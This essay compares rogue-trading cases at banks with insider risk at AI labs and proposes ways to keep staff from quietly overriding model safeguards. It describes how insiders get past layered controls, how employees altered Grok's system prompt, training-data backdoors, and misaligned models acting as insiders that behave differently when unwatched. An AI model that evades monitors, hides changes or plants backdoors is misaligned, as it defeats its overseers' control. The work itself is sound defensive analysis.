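# How insiders defeat layered controls, and how AI labs can stop staff from quietly overriding model safeguards

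## Layered controls and the insiders who can defeat them

An internal control is a rule, check or technical barrier that an organization uses to prevent a harmful act or reveal it afterwards. Large organizations rarely rely on just one. They use layered controls, which are several controls in a row, so that a forged record or a reckless trade has to get past all of them before it does serious damage. An insider is a person with legitimate access to the systems that the controls protect, such as an employee, a contractor, a manager or sometimes an auditor.

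Between 1995 and 2012, six banks with layered controls each lost from about $700 million to more than $7 billion through employees who knew how the layers worked. The companies that build the most capable AI models (AI labs) now have a similar problem. Their staff have access to model safeguards, meaning anything that limits what a model does or who may use it, and some of them can override (set aside) a safeguard, with or without the authority to do so. *Federal Internal Control Standards*, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) rulebook for federal agencies, states that disgruntled or former employees may have a motive to do harm and are better equipped to succeed than outsiders, because they have more access and know more about how the organization works.

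### Controls and the three lines of defence

A preventive control stops an unwanted event before it happens, as when a payment system refuses to release money until a second person has approved the transfer. A detective control finds the event afterwards, as when an accountant compares the bank's statement with the company's ledger at the end of the month. GAO points out that the value of a detective control depends on how fast somebody corrects what it finds. A month's delay does little harm with a padded expense claim, but it can ruin a bank whose losses grow every day. A detective control is no use against somebody who has already copied an AI model and left with it.

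Segregation of duties divides a task so that no one person can act, record the action and check the record. GAO's version separates authorizing a transaction, recording it, reviewing it and handling the money or goods. Dual authorization is narrower and requires two people to approve a sensitive action. Reconciliation compares two records of the same thing that different people made independently, and it loses its value once one person can write both.

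Banks sort the people who run these controls into "three lines of defence": the business, an independent risk or compliance function, and internal audit. The Basel Committee, where bank supervisors agree on common standards, sets out their current duties in *Operational risk* (2026). The business must identify the risks in its own work, set up controls against them and report whatever the controls fail to cover. It includes finance, personnel, operations and technology, so the clerks who settle trades are in the first line with the traders. The risk function forms its own view of whether the controls work, challenges the business and keeps evidence that it has done so. Internal audit reviews everyone, including whether the risk function is independent, and reports to the board.

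Small banks may not be able to afford a separate risk department, so the Basel Committee lets them rely on separated duties and independent review instead. The Institute of Internal Auditors' *Statements of Position* (2026) call for special safeguards when a head of audit also takes on risk or compliance work, since the auditors would otherwise be judging their own boss's work.

The three lines divide responsibility, but they don't guarantee that each line has its own source of information. If the risk function and the auditors both work from records a trader can alter, one false record misleads all three lines.

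### A trading floor in plain terms

The front office trades. The middle office measures the traders' risk and profit each day and holds them to the rules. The back office confirms each trade with the other party, moves the money and keeps the books.

A position is anything a trader holds that gains or loses as prices move. A hedge is a second position, chosen because it should gain when the first one loses. Suppose a trader buys €500 million of futures on a share index (contracts to buy at a later date for a price fixed now) and sells €490 million of very similar contracts. The nominal exposure is the total size of both positions regardless of direction, or €990 million. The net exposure is the difference between them, or €10 million. If the index falls by 4%, the purchase loses €20 million, the hedge gains €19.6 million, and the bank is down €400,000. Traders need approval to exceed a set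 level of risk, called a limit. If this trader's limit is €50 million of net exposure, the bank will see nothing wrong with these positions.

Now suppose the €490 million sale is fictitious. The trader entered it into the bank's system, but no outside party agreed to it. The screens still show a net exposure of €10 million and a loss of €400,000, but the bank has actually lost €20 million.

Some of the evidence is outside the trader's control. A confirmation is a message in which the other party agrees to the terms of a trade, and an honest party won't confirm a trade that never took place. A margin payment is cash that an exchange demands as security when a position loses value, and the exchange will still require €20 million on the real contracts. Nominal exposure can also be a warning sign, because €990 million is a lot of trading for someone with only €10 million at stake. In many rogue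 trading cases, the trader kept colleagues from looking at one of these or from understanding what they saw.

### Five ways past a control

An insider seldom has to break a control. In the bank cases the controls mostly kept running, and the insider either kept them from raising an alarm or made sure nobody acted on the alarms they raised. Insiders do this in five main ways.

The crudest way to defeat layered controls is to run both an activity and the check on it. Nick Leeson ran both trading and settlement for Barings in Singapore, and Toshihide Iguchi had a similar combination of roles at Daiwa's New York branch. The equivalent in an AI lab would be an engineer who can switch off a filter and edit the log of that change.

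Other insiders use the exceptions that a control permits. Banks need these exceptions so that staff can correct a mistaken entry, or confirm a trade late if it settles far in the future. Jérôme Kerviel at Société Générale and Kweku Adoboli at UBS used exceptions like these to create fictitious hedges. AI labs need exceptions too, above all for researchers who have to study a model with its safeguards off.

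Even when a control works and alerts a checker to an anomaly, the insider can get the alert closed with a story, perhaps backed by a document, if the checker doesn't verify it independently. John Rusnak, a currency trader at the American bank Allfirst, supplied false confirmations for options that did not exist.

An insider with more authority can change the limit itself, or how compliance with it is measured, so that a trader stays within it. In January 2012, JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office adopted a new risk model that roughly halved the measured risk of its positions. The losses on those positions became public a few months later.

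Senior staff can also use their authority to set aside a control that binds everyone else, which auditors call management override. GAO tells agencies to consider it as a separate risk, because an override makes fraud more likely even when it isn't fraudulent itself. Junior colleagues find an override hard to recognize because it looks like an instruction from someone entitled to give it.

| Bank | Year the loss came out | Loss | Main way past the controls |
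|---|---|---|---|
| Barings | 1995 | £827 million | Both sides: one man ran trading and settlement |
| Daiwa | 1995 | $1.1 billion | Both sides: one man traded bonds and controlled the records of them |
| Allfirst | 2002 | $691 million | A story: false confirmations for invented options |
| Société Générale | 2008 | €4.9 billion | Exceptions: fictitious trades that he cancelled before anyone confirmed them |
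| UBS | 2011 | $2.3 billion | Exceptions: fictitious trades with distant settlement dates |
| JPMorgan | 2012 | $6.2 billion | The limit: a new model that lowered measured risk |

The last column is simplified, since most of these people used several methods at once. None of the six cases is mainly one of override, probably because of whom the table covers. A trader hiding losses, for example, lacks the authority to override a control. The absence of override cases is little reassurance for an AI lab, because the people with the most power over its safeguards may be the ones who run the company.

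### What an AI lab has to guard

The most valuable thing in an AI lab is the file containing a model's weights, the many billions of numbers that training produces. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. The first and longest phase of training gives the model its abilities, and later safety training teaches it to refuse dangerous requests. When people use the model, a system prompt (instructions placed before anything the user types) sets its role and manner. Classifiers, usually smaller models, scan inputs and outputs and block whatever looks dangerous. Access rules determine who may use the model.

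Labs also keep versions of their models without some of these safeguards. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) describes the helpful-only model, which complies with every request, including harmful ones. Labs have good reasons to keep one. A lab that wants to know how much a model could help someone make a biological weapon learns little from a version that refuses to answer, so Anthropic used a helpful-only version of its Claude Mythos Preview in a virology trial. But while such a version exists, some employees can use a working model without the usual refusals.

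Labs often use their own models internally well before release. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before the public could. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview was available inside Anthropic for at least six weeks before the company announced it. During this period, staff can use the lab's strongest model, while outsiders have had little or no chance to examine it. Stix and colleagues suspect that safeguards are also weaker then, because safeguards often reduce a model's capability and a lab has less reputation at stake with its employees than with customers. They admit that this is partly guesswork, since labs publish so little about internal use.

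Capability thresholds work roughly like limits on a trading floor. A lab sets them out in its safety framework, a published policy on which capabilities require which protections. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, found such frameworks at twelve companies, nine of which had capability thresholds (*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, 2025). OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels. A model that reaches "High" must have adequate safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches "Critical" must have them even during development. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out the Critical level for a coming model, Astra.

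Within two weeks OpenAI had paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) and was preparing a new version of the framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause development if safeguards were not ready in time, but the company substantially rewrote that policy in February 2026, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI. Both companies acted openly, and a revision may well be an improvement. Still, labs write the limits that apply to them, which traders at a bank do not normally do.

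Labs disclose little about which staff can access or change each of these things, so this account is inferred mostly from the nature of the work. Researchers who run training and engineers who maintain the computing clusters can generally access the weights. The teams responsible for the later phases of training decide what the model refuses. Product engineers edit system prompts, and a safeguards team tunes the classifiers. Red-teamers, who attack a model to find its weaknesses, use the helpful-only versions. Executives approve the thresholds, usually on the advice of safety staff.

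Delaney and colleagues want labs to tell regulators how many people can use an internal model, fine-tune it (train it further) or access its weights. These kinds of access give people very different amounts of power. Fine-tuning can undo safety training, and someone who takes the weights can run the model without the lab's classifiers and logs. Even control of the system prompt can matter. Stix and colleagues recount that the prompt of xAI's Grok 3 at one point included an instruction to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation.

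AI oversight staff are the people who test, monitor or approve models, whether they work inside the lab or for an outside body. The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which labs may sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, divides responsibility for the gravest risks in a way that any bank would recognize. Executives such as the head of research own the risks of what they build. Another executive, for instance a chief risk officer, monitors those risks and must not also be in charge of research or products. An audit function gives assurance, and a committee of the board or an independent body oversees the whole. (Smaller companies get a lighter version.)

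AI labs arrange oversight differently. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders that reviews the evidence and recommends to top leadership whether a model is safe enough to deploy. Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust that is separate from management. Since April 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has let the Trust request outside review of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers. Oversight staff are also insiders. An evaluator may have access to a helpful-only model and know which tests decide a release and what the monitors miss.

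### Malicious insiders, well-meaning ones, and models

AI labs have to guard against both spies and thieves, the people the word "insider" suggests. Delaney and colleagues list grievance, ideology and work for a foreign state among the possible motives. They also quote Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, in which the company admitted that its security standard at the time did not cover "sophisticated insiders".

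Many insiders think they are helping. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) points out that US government definitions of insider risk do not require malice. Under them, the harm may be unwitting, and the insider may believe the act is righteous or harmless. Leeson and Kerviel took unapproved risks and hid them, but they hoped to make money, not to ruin their banks. Similarly, an engineer at an AI lab who is sure that a classifier is blocking honest medical researchers might make it less strict for a few days without telling anyone.

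Background checks will not find this engineer, who has nothing to hide when the lab hires them, and colleagues may even help. But someone who feels no guilt has less reason to falsify a log, so an ordinary detective control is more likely to catch them. A control that checks whether the right people approved a change works on both kinds of insider, because it does not depend on judging anyone's motives.

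Labs now give models access to code, training systems and security tools. Pistillo and colleagues argue that a misaligned model with this access, one whose goals differ from what its developers intended, poses a risk "functionally indistinguishable" from that posed by people. They also argue that existing insider programmes leave a gap because most define an insider as a person. The Code of Practice includes both AI models and senior management in its definition of insider threats. Delaney and colleagues ask whether people and models have the means, motive and opportunity to do harm, but they want a separate argument for each.

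Treating the risks from staff and from models separately seems better when designing safeguards, because the remedies differ. A lab can place a model in a thousand staged situations and see what it does when it appears to be unwatched, which no employer can do to an employee. A model may also do more work in an hour than its human checkers can read in a week. People have recognized authority, which models mostly lack, to grant exceptions, rewrite a threshold or tell a colleague to drop a question. The two risks can also combine, since an employee with ill intent can use a powerful internal model.

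### Why another layer helps less against an insider

Suppose a bank has five checks, and each misses 20% of random errors. If the checks are independent, meaning that an error that gets past one is no more likely than any other to get past the next, then 0.2⁵ = 0.032% of errors get past all five, or about one in 3,000. A sixth check of the same quality would reduce that to about one in 15,600. This is a strong argument for using layered controls against honest mistakes.

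Unlike a random error, an insider can deliberately get past every check. If all five checks draw on the same trade record, a person who can write that record gets past all five every time, and adding more checks that rely on it would not help. Even if the checks have no gap in common, someone who knows a gap in each and can shape a single act to fit through all of them succeeds just as surely.

A small proportion of such acts is enough to spoil the calculation. Let *p* be the share of random errors that each check misses, *n* the number of checks, and *g* the share of harmful acts that go through a gap common to all of them. The share that escapes is then

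*g* + (1 − *g*) × *pⁿ*

If *g* is 1%, and *p* and *n* are unchanged, the result is 1.03%, about 32 times the figure for independent checks. Adding a sixth check lowers it only to 1.006%. Halving the common gap lowers it to 0.53% without any new check.

By the same arithmetic, if an insider can get past four of the five checks at will but can't tamper with the evidence behind the fifth, that one independent check cuts the chance of success from 100% to 20%. A trader hiding a loss has to pass again every month, so the chance of lasting two months is 4%, and three months 0.8%. These figures hold only if each month's result doesn't depend on earlier ones, but a clerk who accepted an explanation in January is quite likely to accept it again in February.

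Stix and colleagues recommend a "Swiss cheese" arrangement for internal deployment, in which different measures cover the holes in one another. The approach is sound, and their proposal does ask for layers that address different threats, but an insider can see where the holes are, and some insiders can move them. Delaney and colleagues therefore put more trust in access controls and monitoring that a lab regularly attacks in tests than in those that exist only on paper. Before adding a layer, a lab needs to know who can change it and where its information comes from. If the answers are the same as for the existing layers, the new one will catch more honest mistakes but very few insiders.

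## List who can change each safeguard, then divide those powers

Barings, a London merchant bank, collapsed in February 1995 because one employee made trades and also controlled the records of them. The bank's own auditors had described this weakness in the summer of 1994. The official account is *Report into the collapse of Barings Bank* (1995), by the Bank of England's Board of Banking Supervision.

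### Barings

Nick Leeson became general manager and head trader of Barings Futures Singapore, a small subsidiary, in 1992. Before he learned to trade, he had learned the paperwork in junior clerical jobs in London, including one in operations at Morgan Stanley (Shale, *Euromoney*).

Leeson was authorized to do "switching" between the exchanges in Singapore and Osaka. If a futures contract on Japan's Nikkei share index cost slightly less in one city than in the other, he could buy in the cheaper market, sell in the more expensive one and keep the difference. The two positions should cancel out, so managers in London thought the business carried almost no risk. But Leeson spent two and a half years making large one-way bets on Japanese shares and bonds, according to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995).

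He hid them in an error account numbered 88888. *Barings Plc (In Liquidation) v Coopers & Lybrand (2003)*, Maitland Chambers' summary of a High Court ruling on the auditors, describes how he used it. He booked unauthorized trades there, moved unmatched positions there at the end of a day, and altered the prices of legitimate trades at the account's expense. This made him look like a star trader while he was losing money. For example, if he bought a contract for 100 and sold it for 99, he could record the sale at 102 and charge the missing 3 to account 88888. His official book would then show a profit of 2 instead of a loss of 1.

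Leeson brought the account's balance to zero each time Barings drew up its accounts, because the growing deficit would otherwise have stood out. In September 1992 he got London to send a payment, which arrived on 1 October, and entered it in the books as received on 30 September. From February 1993 he had false entries made at the end of most months and reversed them the next day. He also sold options. The seller of an option receives a fee at once and bears any loss later, so the sales covered the deficit while adding to the risk.

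Leeson kept account 88888 out of the reports that went to London, and The Independent quotes a finding that he told his staff to shred one copy of the account's statements and give him the other. A trader without power over the back office could have done little of this.

He still needed cash, because the exchange demanded margin on his real positions. At first he used money that customers had deposited beyond what the exchange required. By early 1994 this was not enough, so he began asking London for US dollars that were not linked to any particular customer, and London sent them. Kenneth Clarke, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, told Parliament that nobody had independently checked the requests or tried to reconcile them with known trades (Hansard, 1995). Managers believed they were lending to clients, but never asked why they had lent more than £300 million against client collateral of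 about £31 million. According to The Independent, the subsidiary had received about £742 million by the end, roughly twice the whole group's capital.

Barings' hidden loss grew from over £20 million at the end of 1993 to over £200 million a year later, and to £827 million by 27 February 1995. The Reserve Bank of Australia notes that Barings had about £350 million of capital at the end of 1994, so it might have survived if somebody had found the loss then.

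In August 1994, internal auditors reviewed Barings' Singapore office and warned that "controls could be overridden by the general manager", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Barings Brass Apparently Knew of Risky Investments* (1995). They recommended that the general manager, Leeson, stop running the back office. Leeson saw the recommendations and told his superior, Ron Baker, that he could handle the situation. Barings never made the change, partly because of a rivalry over who managed the business, The Independent reported. Managers reportedly told the auditors that the office was too small to divide the work, a reply that the Association of Corporate Treasurers warns other companies against.

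When unexplained balances in Singapore later began to worry managers in London, Barings assigned a regional operations director and Leeson himself to reconcile them. According to The Independent, the bank also asked another executive to go out and supervise the back office, but he declined. The head of the Singapore office accepted that Leeson's duties should be split only in February 1995, the month Barings collapsed. Inspectors appointed in Singapore concluded that the bank could probably have saved itself until about then. The Independent reports that losses at the end of January were only a quarter of their eventual total.

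The High Court found in 2003 that one person usually ran both offices at a small Singapore broker, and that this raised the risk of unauthorized trading only minimally. That is evidence against the need to divide the powers, but the court was deciding what an outside auditor should have suspected in 1992 and 1993, before London was sending hundreds of millions of pounds. If most small brokers worked this way, each was relying on one manager's honesty, and honest managers are common enough for that to look safe for years.

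### Daiwa

Daiwa's New York branch had the same weakness for longer. Toshihide Iguchi ran the department that kept custody of securities for the bank and its customers. In 1984 he began trading US government bonds while still doing the custody work. He lost about $200,000 early on, traded to win it back, and lost $1.1 billion over the next eleven years.

Iguchi covered the losses by selling bonds that were supposed to be in custody. Another bank, Bankers Trust, held the bonds and sent Daiwa statements listing them. These statements were the independent evidence, but they went to Iguchi, who replaced them with forgeries that still listed the bonds he had sold. He paid customers the interest they were due on those bonds and bought replacements when customers wanted to sell.

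No control caught Iguchi, who confessed in a letter to Daiwa's president in July 1995. The bank waited about two months to tell the US authorities, and later pleaded guilty to criminal charges and paid a $340 million fine.

### The rule, and the teams that break it

Both banks ignored segregation of duties, the rule that no one person should carry out an action, record it and check the record. A spokesman for Singapore's finance ministry, filmed by Reuters, called the separation of trading from settlement a fundamental principle of internal control, and few bankers in 1995 would have disagreed. But some kinds of team have a good reason to make an exception.

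A small team breaks the rule because it has too few people. When an office has one person who understands settlement, that person settles.

A fast-growing team may start with a reasonable arrangement and keep it too long. In 1992, Barings Futures Singapore only executed orders for other parts of the group and their clients. It began trading on its own account in 1993, which made it far more dangerous for Leeson to hold both of his jobs, but nobody divided them. AI labs are prone to the same mistake. An engineer who wrote the first version of a filter over a weekend may still be its only maintainer when millions of people depend on it.

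In expert teams, the only people who can check an expert's work may be the expert's friends, or there may be nobody who can. Managers are also afraid to annoy someone they can't replace. The audit report that criticized Leeson's powers also said that keeping him as long as possible would help maintain profits, according to The Independent. At one point he apparently produced over 60% of the revenue of Barings' worldwide derivatives business. Managers at an AI lab may be just as reluctant to annoy the few people who understand its safety training.

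### A table of powers

A lab can apply the rule by listing every safeguard and recording who can change it, who would learn of a change without being told by the person who made it, and who could erase or alter the record of the change. The answers should come from the permissions in the lab's systems, because an organization chart shows who is supposed to have access, which may differ from who actually has it. The lab then finds and removes every path to changing a safeguard that one person controls from start to finish.

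This section's example is an invented lab with 50 technical staff in five roles: 20 product engineers, 15 training researchers, 6 safeguards engineers, 5 evaluators and 4 infrastructure administrators, who run the machines. The lab has six safeguards to protect, most of which appeared in the previous section. The exemption list, which is new here, names the users whose requests the classifier skips, such as a vaccine laboratory that it kept blocking.

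A single-person path exists wherever someone in a role can change a safeguard and hide the change from everyone else. At the start, administrators have such a path through all six safeguards because they can edit everything and delete any record. Product engineers and safeguards engineers can both edit the exemption list, a shared spreadsheet that keeps no history. Safeguards engineers also set the classifier's threshold and keep the only record of its past values. Researchers can rewrite the history of the safety-training data, and evaluators can overwrite their own results. Product engineers can also edit the system prompt, but they can't hide those changes because their colleagues read an edit history that product engineers can't alter.

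| Safeguard | Could change it unseen before | Can change it after | Get notice of each change after | Paths before | Paths after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Administrators | Product engineers | Safeguards engineers | 1 | 0 |
| Classifier threshold | Safeguards engineers, administrators | Safeguards engineers | Evaluators | 2 | 0 |
| Exemption list | Product engineers, safeguards engineers, administrators | Safeguards engineers | Evaluators | 3 | 0 |
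| Safety-training data | Researchers, administrators | Researchers | Safeguards engineers | 2 | 0 |
| Evaluation results | Evaluators, administrators | Evaluators | Safeguards engineers | 2 | 0 |
| Logs | Administrators | Administrators, who can't delete | Evaluators | 1 | 1 |
| Total | | | | 11 | 1 |

The lab makes three changes to get from 11 paths to one. It gives each safeguard a single role that can edit it. It automatically notifies people in a different role, who can't make such edits themselves, of every edit. And it copies all records to storage that an outside company locks against deletion for a year. Administrators lose their permanent right to edit the other five safeguards. When they need to repair something, they get temporary access, and their edits trigger the same notice.

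Administrators control the machines that produce the logs, so they could still make those machines write false records. The lab could require a second person's approval for changes to the logging software, or compare the logs with records from elsewhere.

The lab can see where to begin by counting people instead of roles. Before the changes, each of the 50 staff can secretly alter at least one safeguard, and there are 76 such pairs of person and safeguard. The exemption list accounts for 30 of them. Moving the list to a system whose history the engineers can't edit, and having someone read that history, would alone remove 26. After all the changes, only four pairs are left, one for each administrator.

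The notices should go to people who have a reason to question the changes. Researchers would understand the evaluation results best, but their own model is being tested, so they have little reason to complain about a result that is too good. Product engineers would be happy to see more customers exempted. The Association of Corporate Treasurers recommends separate reporting lines for front and back office staff. The person who changes a safeguard and the person who receives the notice need the same separation, because a manager in charge of both could tell them to ignore it. The recipient also has to examine the notices. Barings staff in London had some information about account 88888 but never analysed it.

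The list should include who can grant permissions. Removing an administrator's right to edit the exemption list achieves nothing if he can grant it back to himself. The list should also include AI agents, because a product engineer who can instruct an agent with an administrator's permissions effectively has those permissions too.

The count treats all paths alike, but some changes are harder to undo than others. Someone can reverse a bad classifier threshold in a minute once they notice it, while bad training data may have a lasting effect on the model. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports on a US intelligence research programme that spent years looking for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular trigger sets off. An attacker can plant one by tampering with training data, and it stays dormant during normal testing. The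 programme developed ways to detect backdoors in smaller models, but the paper describes large language models as an unsolved problem and says that nobody can yet be sure of having removed a backdoor completely. A notice that arrives after training is therefore a weak control, so the second role needs to review changes to training data before the run starts.

### What labs disclose about access

The table is based on least privilege, the principle that people should have only the access their current work requires. Labs often apply it through access tiers, so that fewer people can fine-tune an internal model than can use it, and fewer still can access the weights.

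Labs publish some details about how they protect the top tier. When Anthropic activated stronger protections in May 2025, it described more than 100 security controls, including a rule that two people must authorize access to weights. Labs publish much less about how many people are in each tier. According to its documentation for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic used helpful-only versions in the virology trial and in tests of influence operations and of evading safeguards. But no major lab appears to have published how many of its staff can use such a version.

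Delaney and colleagues ask labs to report this number and the headcount for each tier in their April 2026 guide, written to fit California and New York law and the EU's Code of Practice. The counts would include contractors and cover the weights of retired models that are still highly capable. Labs would also state the criteria for access to each tier, whether they log all interactions, and which sensitive operations need approval from several people. Delaney and colleagues acknowledge that their requests about insiders go beyond current practice.

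They would put these answers in a confidential annex, because describing who has access and how the lab monitors them could help a malicious insider. That is a fair reason to withhold monitoring details, but a weaker one for withholding a rounded count of people with access. An insider would learn almost nothing from that count, and outsiders could use it to see whether the number is growing.

Headcounts by tier would still leave out much of the table of powers. They count the people who can use or alter a model, but someone with no access to the weights may be able to edit the exemption list. Under the guide, an update to a system prompt doesn't by itself require a new report, although the lab may mention it in the next quarterly one. This is sensible, since labs change prompts constantly and regulators would get more notices than they could handle. But it leaves the lab's own staff to catch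 a quiet change to a prompt.

### The ByteDance intern

The best-known accusation of insider sabotage at an AI developer was made against an intern. In October 2024, ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, confirmed that it had dismissed the intern that August for maliciously interfering with the training of models in a research project. Posts on Chinese social media had claimed the sabotage affected more than 8,000 processors and cost tens of millions of dollars. ByteDance called such claims seriously exaggerated and said its commercial models and online services were unaffected.

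The company later alleged that the intern had tampered with code in June and July because of a grievance over how the team allocated resources. In November 2024, Chinese media reported that the company was suing for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) and a public apology. The intern reportedly denied responsibility.

We know that ByteDance dismissed an intern, made its accusation public and went to court, but the accusation itself, the motive and the size of the damage rest on the company's word. ByteDance's public statements also omit the details that would most help a designer of safeguards: what permissions the intern had, who else could have made the same changes, and how anyone noticed. The last two matter for fairness as well as security, because if many people can alter shared training code and the records don't reliably show who did, a company may have trouble proving its case against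 a guilty employee, and an innocent employee may be unable to rebut the accusation.

### Leave and rotation as a test

A table of powers shows how a lab believes its permissions work. An easy way to check the table is to send a staff member away for two weeks.

In *Required Absences from Sensitive Positions* (1996), the Federal Reserve told examiners that banks should keep employees in sensitive posts away from their duties for at least two consecutive weeks a year, because most frauds need the wrongdoer's continual presence. For example, somebody had to make Leeson's month-end entries and then reverse them the next day. Jérôme Kerviel, whose trades at Société Générale also needed constant attention, was reluctant to take leave.

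The Federal Reserve's guidance has two conditions that are easy to neglect. The absent employee must lose remote access to the systems, and colleagues must not carry out the employee's instructions in the meantime. An AI lab needs a third condition, which is that scripts and AI agents running under the employee's account should stop or be taken over by someone else. Otherwise, they can continue the concealment while the employee is away.

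During the two weeks, someone else does the whole job with the written instructions and the ordinary permissions. If that person has to phone the absent engineer to change the classifier's threshold, the lab has learned that it can't hand the job to someone else. The reason may be innocent, but a lab that can't replace an engineer for two weeks would also struggle to overrule or dismiss that engineer. Barings was in more or less the same position with Leeson.

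Rotation, in which people permanently hand over a role, may make them more honest even before they leave it. At a large US bank that lent to companies in Argentina, loan officers rated how likely their borrowers were to repay, and the bank had a policy of reassigning each borrower to a new officer after about three years. *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm* (Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini, 2010) compares the ratings officers gave as the three-year mark approached with those they gave when a handover was less likely.

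Officers who expected a handover reported more bad news, and their ratings predicted repayment more accurately. The bank's lending decisions also responded more to their reports. Hertzberg and colleagues attribute this to career prospects, which suffered less when officers disclosed a problem themselves than when a successor exposed it.

This is better evidence than most on internal controls, because a fixed schedule, rather than a manager's suspicions, largely determined when a handover was due. But it comes from a single bank and concerns officers who were too lenient with their borrowers, which is very different from sabotage. The closest equivalent in an AI lab may be an evaluator who has tested one family of models for years and has gradually stopped mentioning an awkward result. That evaluator might well write a franker report if they knew someone else would run the same tests in a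 few months.

Leave and rotation do little against an act that needs no further work once it is done, such as copying the weights or planting a backdoor.

### Speed and scarce expertise

Researchers may object that divided powers will slow them down. They change training data and filters many times a day, often as experiments, and a lab that made them wait for a colleague's approval each time would fall behind its competitors. It might also do less safety research, much of which consists of such experiments.

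Most of these changes don't require divided powers, because they affect an experimental copy that no customer or colleague relies on. The rule should apply when a change affects a model that people use, or evidence that someone will use to approve one. Most changes covered by the rule need only a notice afterwards, which takes none of the researcher's time. People have to wait only for the few changes that are hard to undo, such as those to the safety-training data of a major model. No published study appears to measure how much this slows an AI lab, so a lab that adopts the rule should record the delays.

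The scarcity of experts is harder to solve. If only three people in a lab can judge whether a set of training examples is sound, reserving one as an independent reviewer may take up a third of that expertise. Appointing someone who doesn't understand the work wouldn't solve the problem. The judge who disqualified three Barings directors called it a truism that managers who don't properly understand a business can't make informed decisions about it, according to the University of Zurich's *Directors' Duties*.

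Still, much of the checking requires less expertise than the work itself. Someone who couldn't design a classifier can confirm that the threshold in use is the one the team agreed on, or ask why the exemption list has 14 names but only 11 written reasons. Barings needed someone in London to match each request for money to a customer and refuse to pay when there wasn't one, which a clerk could have done. Labs can save their scarce experts for substantive questions and let other people keep the records.

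A team of four or five may be unable to divide even that much. It can borrow a record-keeper from another team and require its members to take leave. It shouldn't judge the risk by its headcount. Barings Futures Singapore had a small staff, but by February 1995 Barings had sent it twice the bank's capital.

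## Require a second approval that is a real check

A notice arrives after somebody has made the change. Even if an engineer quickly restores a loosened classifier, nobody can take back the answers the model gave in the meantime. Dual authorization blocks the change until a second person approves it. This helps only if nobody can bypass the second person and that person really checks the change.

### Two unapproved changes to Grok

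In February 2025, users of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, found a new line in its system prompt telling it to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, one of xAI's founders, blamed an employee who had made the change without asking anyone because they thought it would help, as Nolan reported in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (2025). Babuschkin said that Musk had no part in it and that xAI removed the line as soon as people pointed it out.

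Babuschkin also said the system was working as it should, and that he was glad xAI kept its prompts open to users. Users did catch the change, but only after it went live, and nothing inside xAI had stopped one employee from rewriting the chatbot's instructions.

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, somebody changed the prompt of the Grok account that answers posts on X, Musk's social network. Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about baseball or the name of a streaming service. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist, sent Grok a photo from a dog show, asked whether it was true, and got an answer about attacks on white farmers (Newsday, 2025). Because Grok kept making nearly identical points, Golbeck concluded that somebody had hard-coded the response.

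Almost two days after the change, xAI announced that an employee had made an "unauthorized modification" and circumvented the company's code review for prompts. It promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and to add checks to stop employees from changing prompts without review. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, it also promised a team to watch around the clock for bad answers its automated systems missed.

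xAI did not disclose who made the change, as Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* (2025) pointed out, or what happened to the staff involved. It doesn't appear to have explained how they got past the review either, which is what a designer of safeguards would most like to know. An engineer with a forgotten permission can circumvent a review, and so can an executive who tells the reviewer to wave something through. Extra checks on ordinary employees would stop only the engineer.

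xAI did start publishing its prompts. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *System Prompt Transparency* found that the company regularly released the full text for several Grok products, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published none for their leading models. But xAI's published prompts did not always match the ones in use. In July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic remarks, and xAI blamed a prompt that included a line about not being afraid to offend the politically correct. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, the software developer Simon Willison noted that this line was missing from the published prompt history. xAI was updating the published prompts by hand, and Willison suggested publishing each prompt automatically when it goes live.

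As of late 2026, there seems to be no public evidence on whether an xAI employee can still change a prompt alone. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) names xAI among five companies whose updated safety frameworks sometimes lack independent audits and clear decision authority. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that xAI fell from fourth to seventh in that index and received a failing grade. These judgements cover xAI's safety work in general, so they don't show whether its prompt reviews now work.

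### A warning is not a block

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell $58 million of European shares. The trader typed 58 million into the box for the number of index units instead of the box for their value, which created orders for 349 stocks worth $444 billion. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Financial Conduct Authority, the UK's markets regulator, states that the error was not deliberate.

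One figure on the screen, the number of units multiplied by the index's price, should have exposed the mistake. But a data feed was down, so the software used a price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected to see. A pop-up then listed 711 warning messages, of which 18 were visible without scrolling. It offered two buttons, "Override soft warnings" and "Cancel all", and the trader chose to override.

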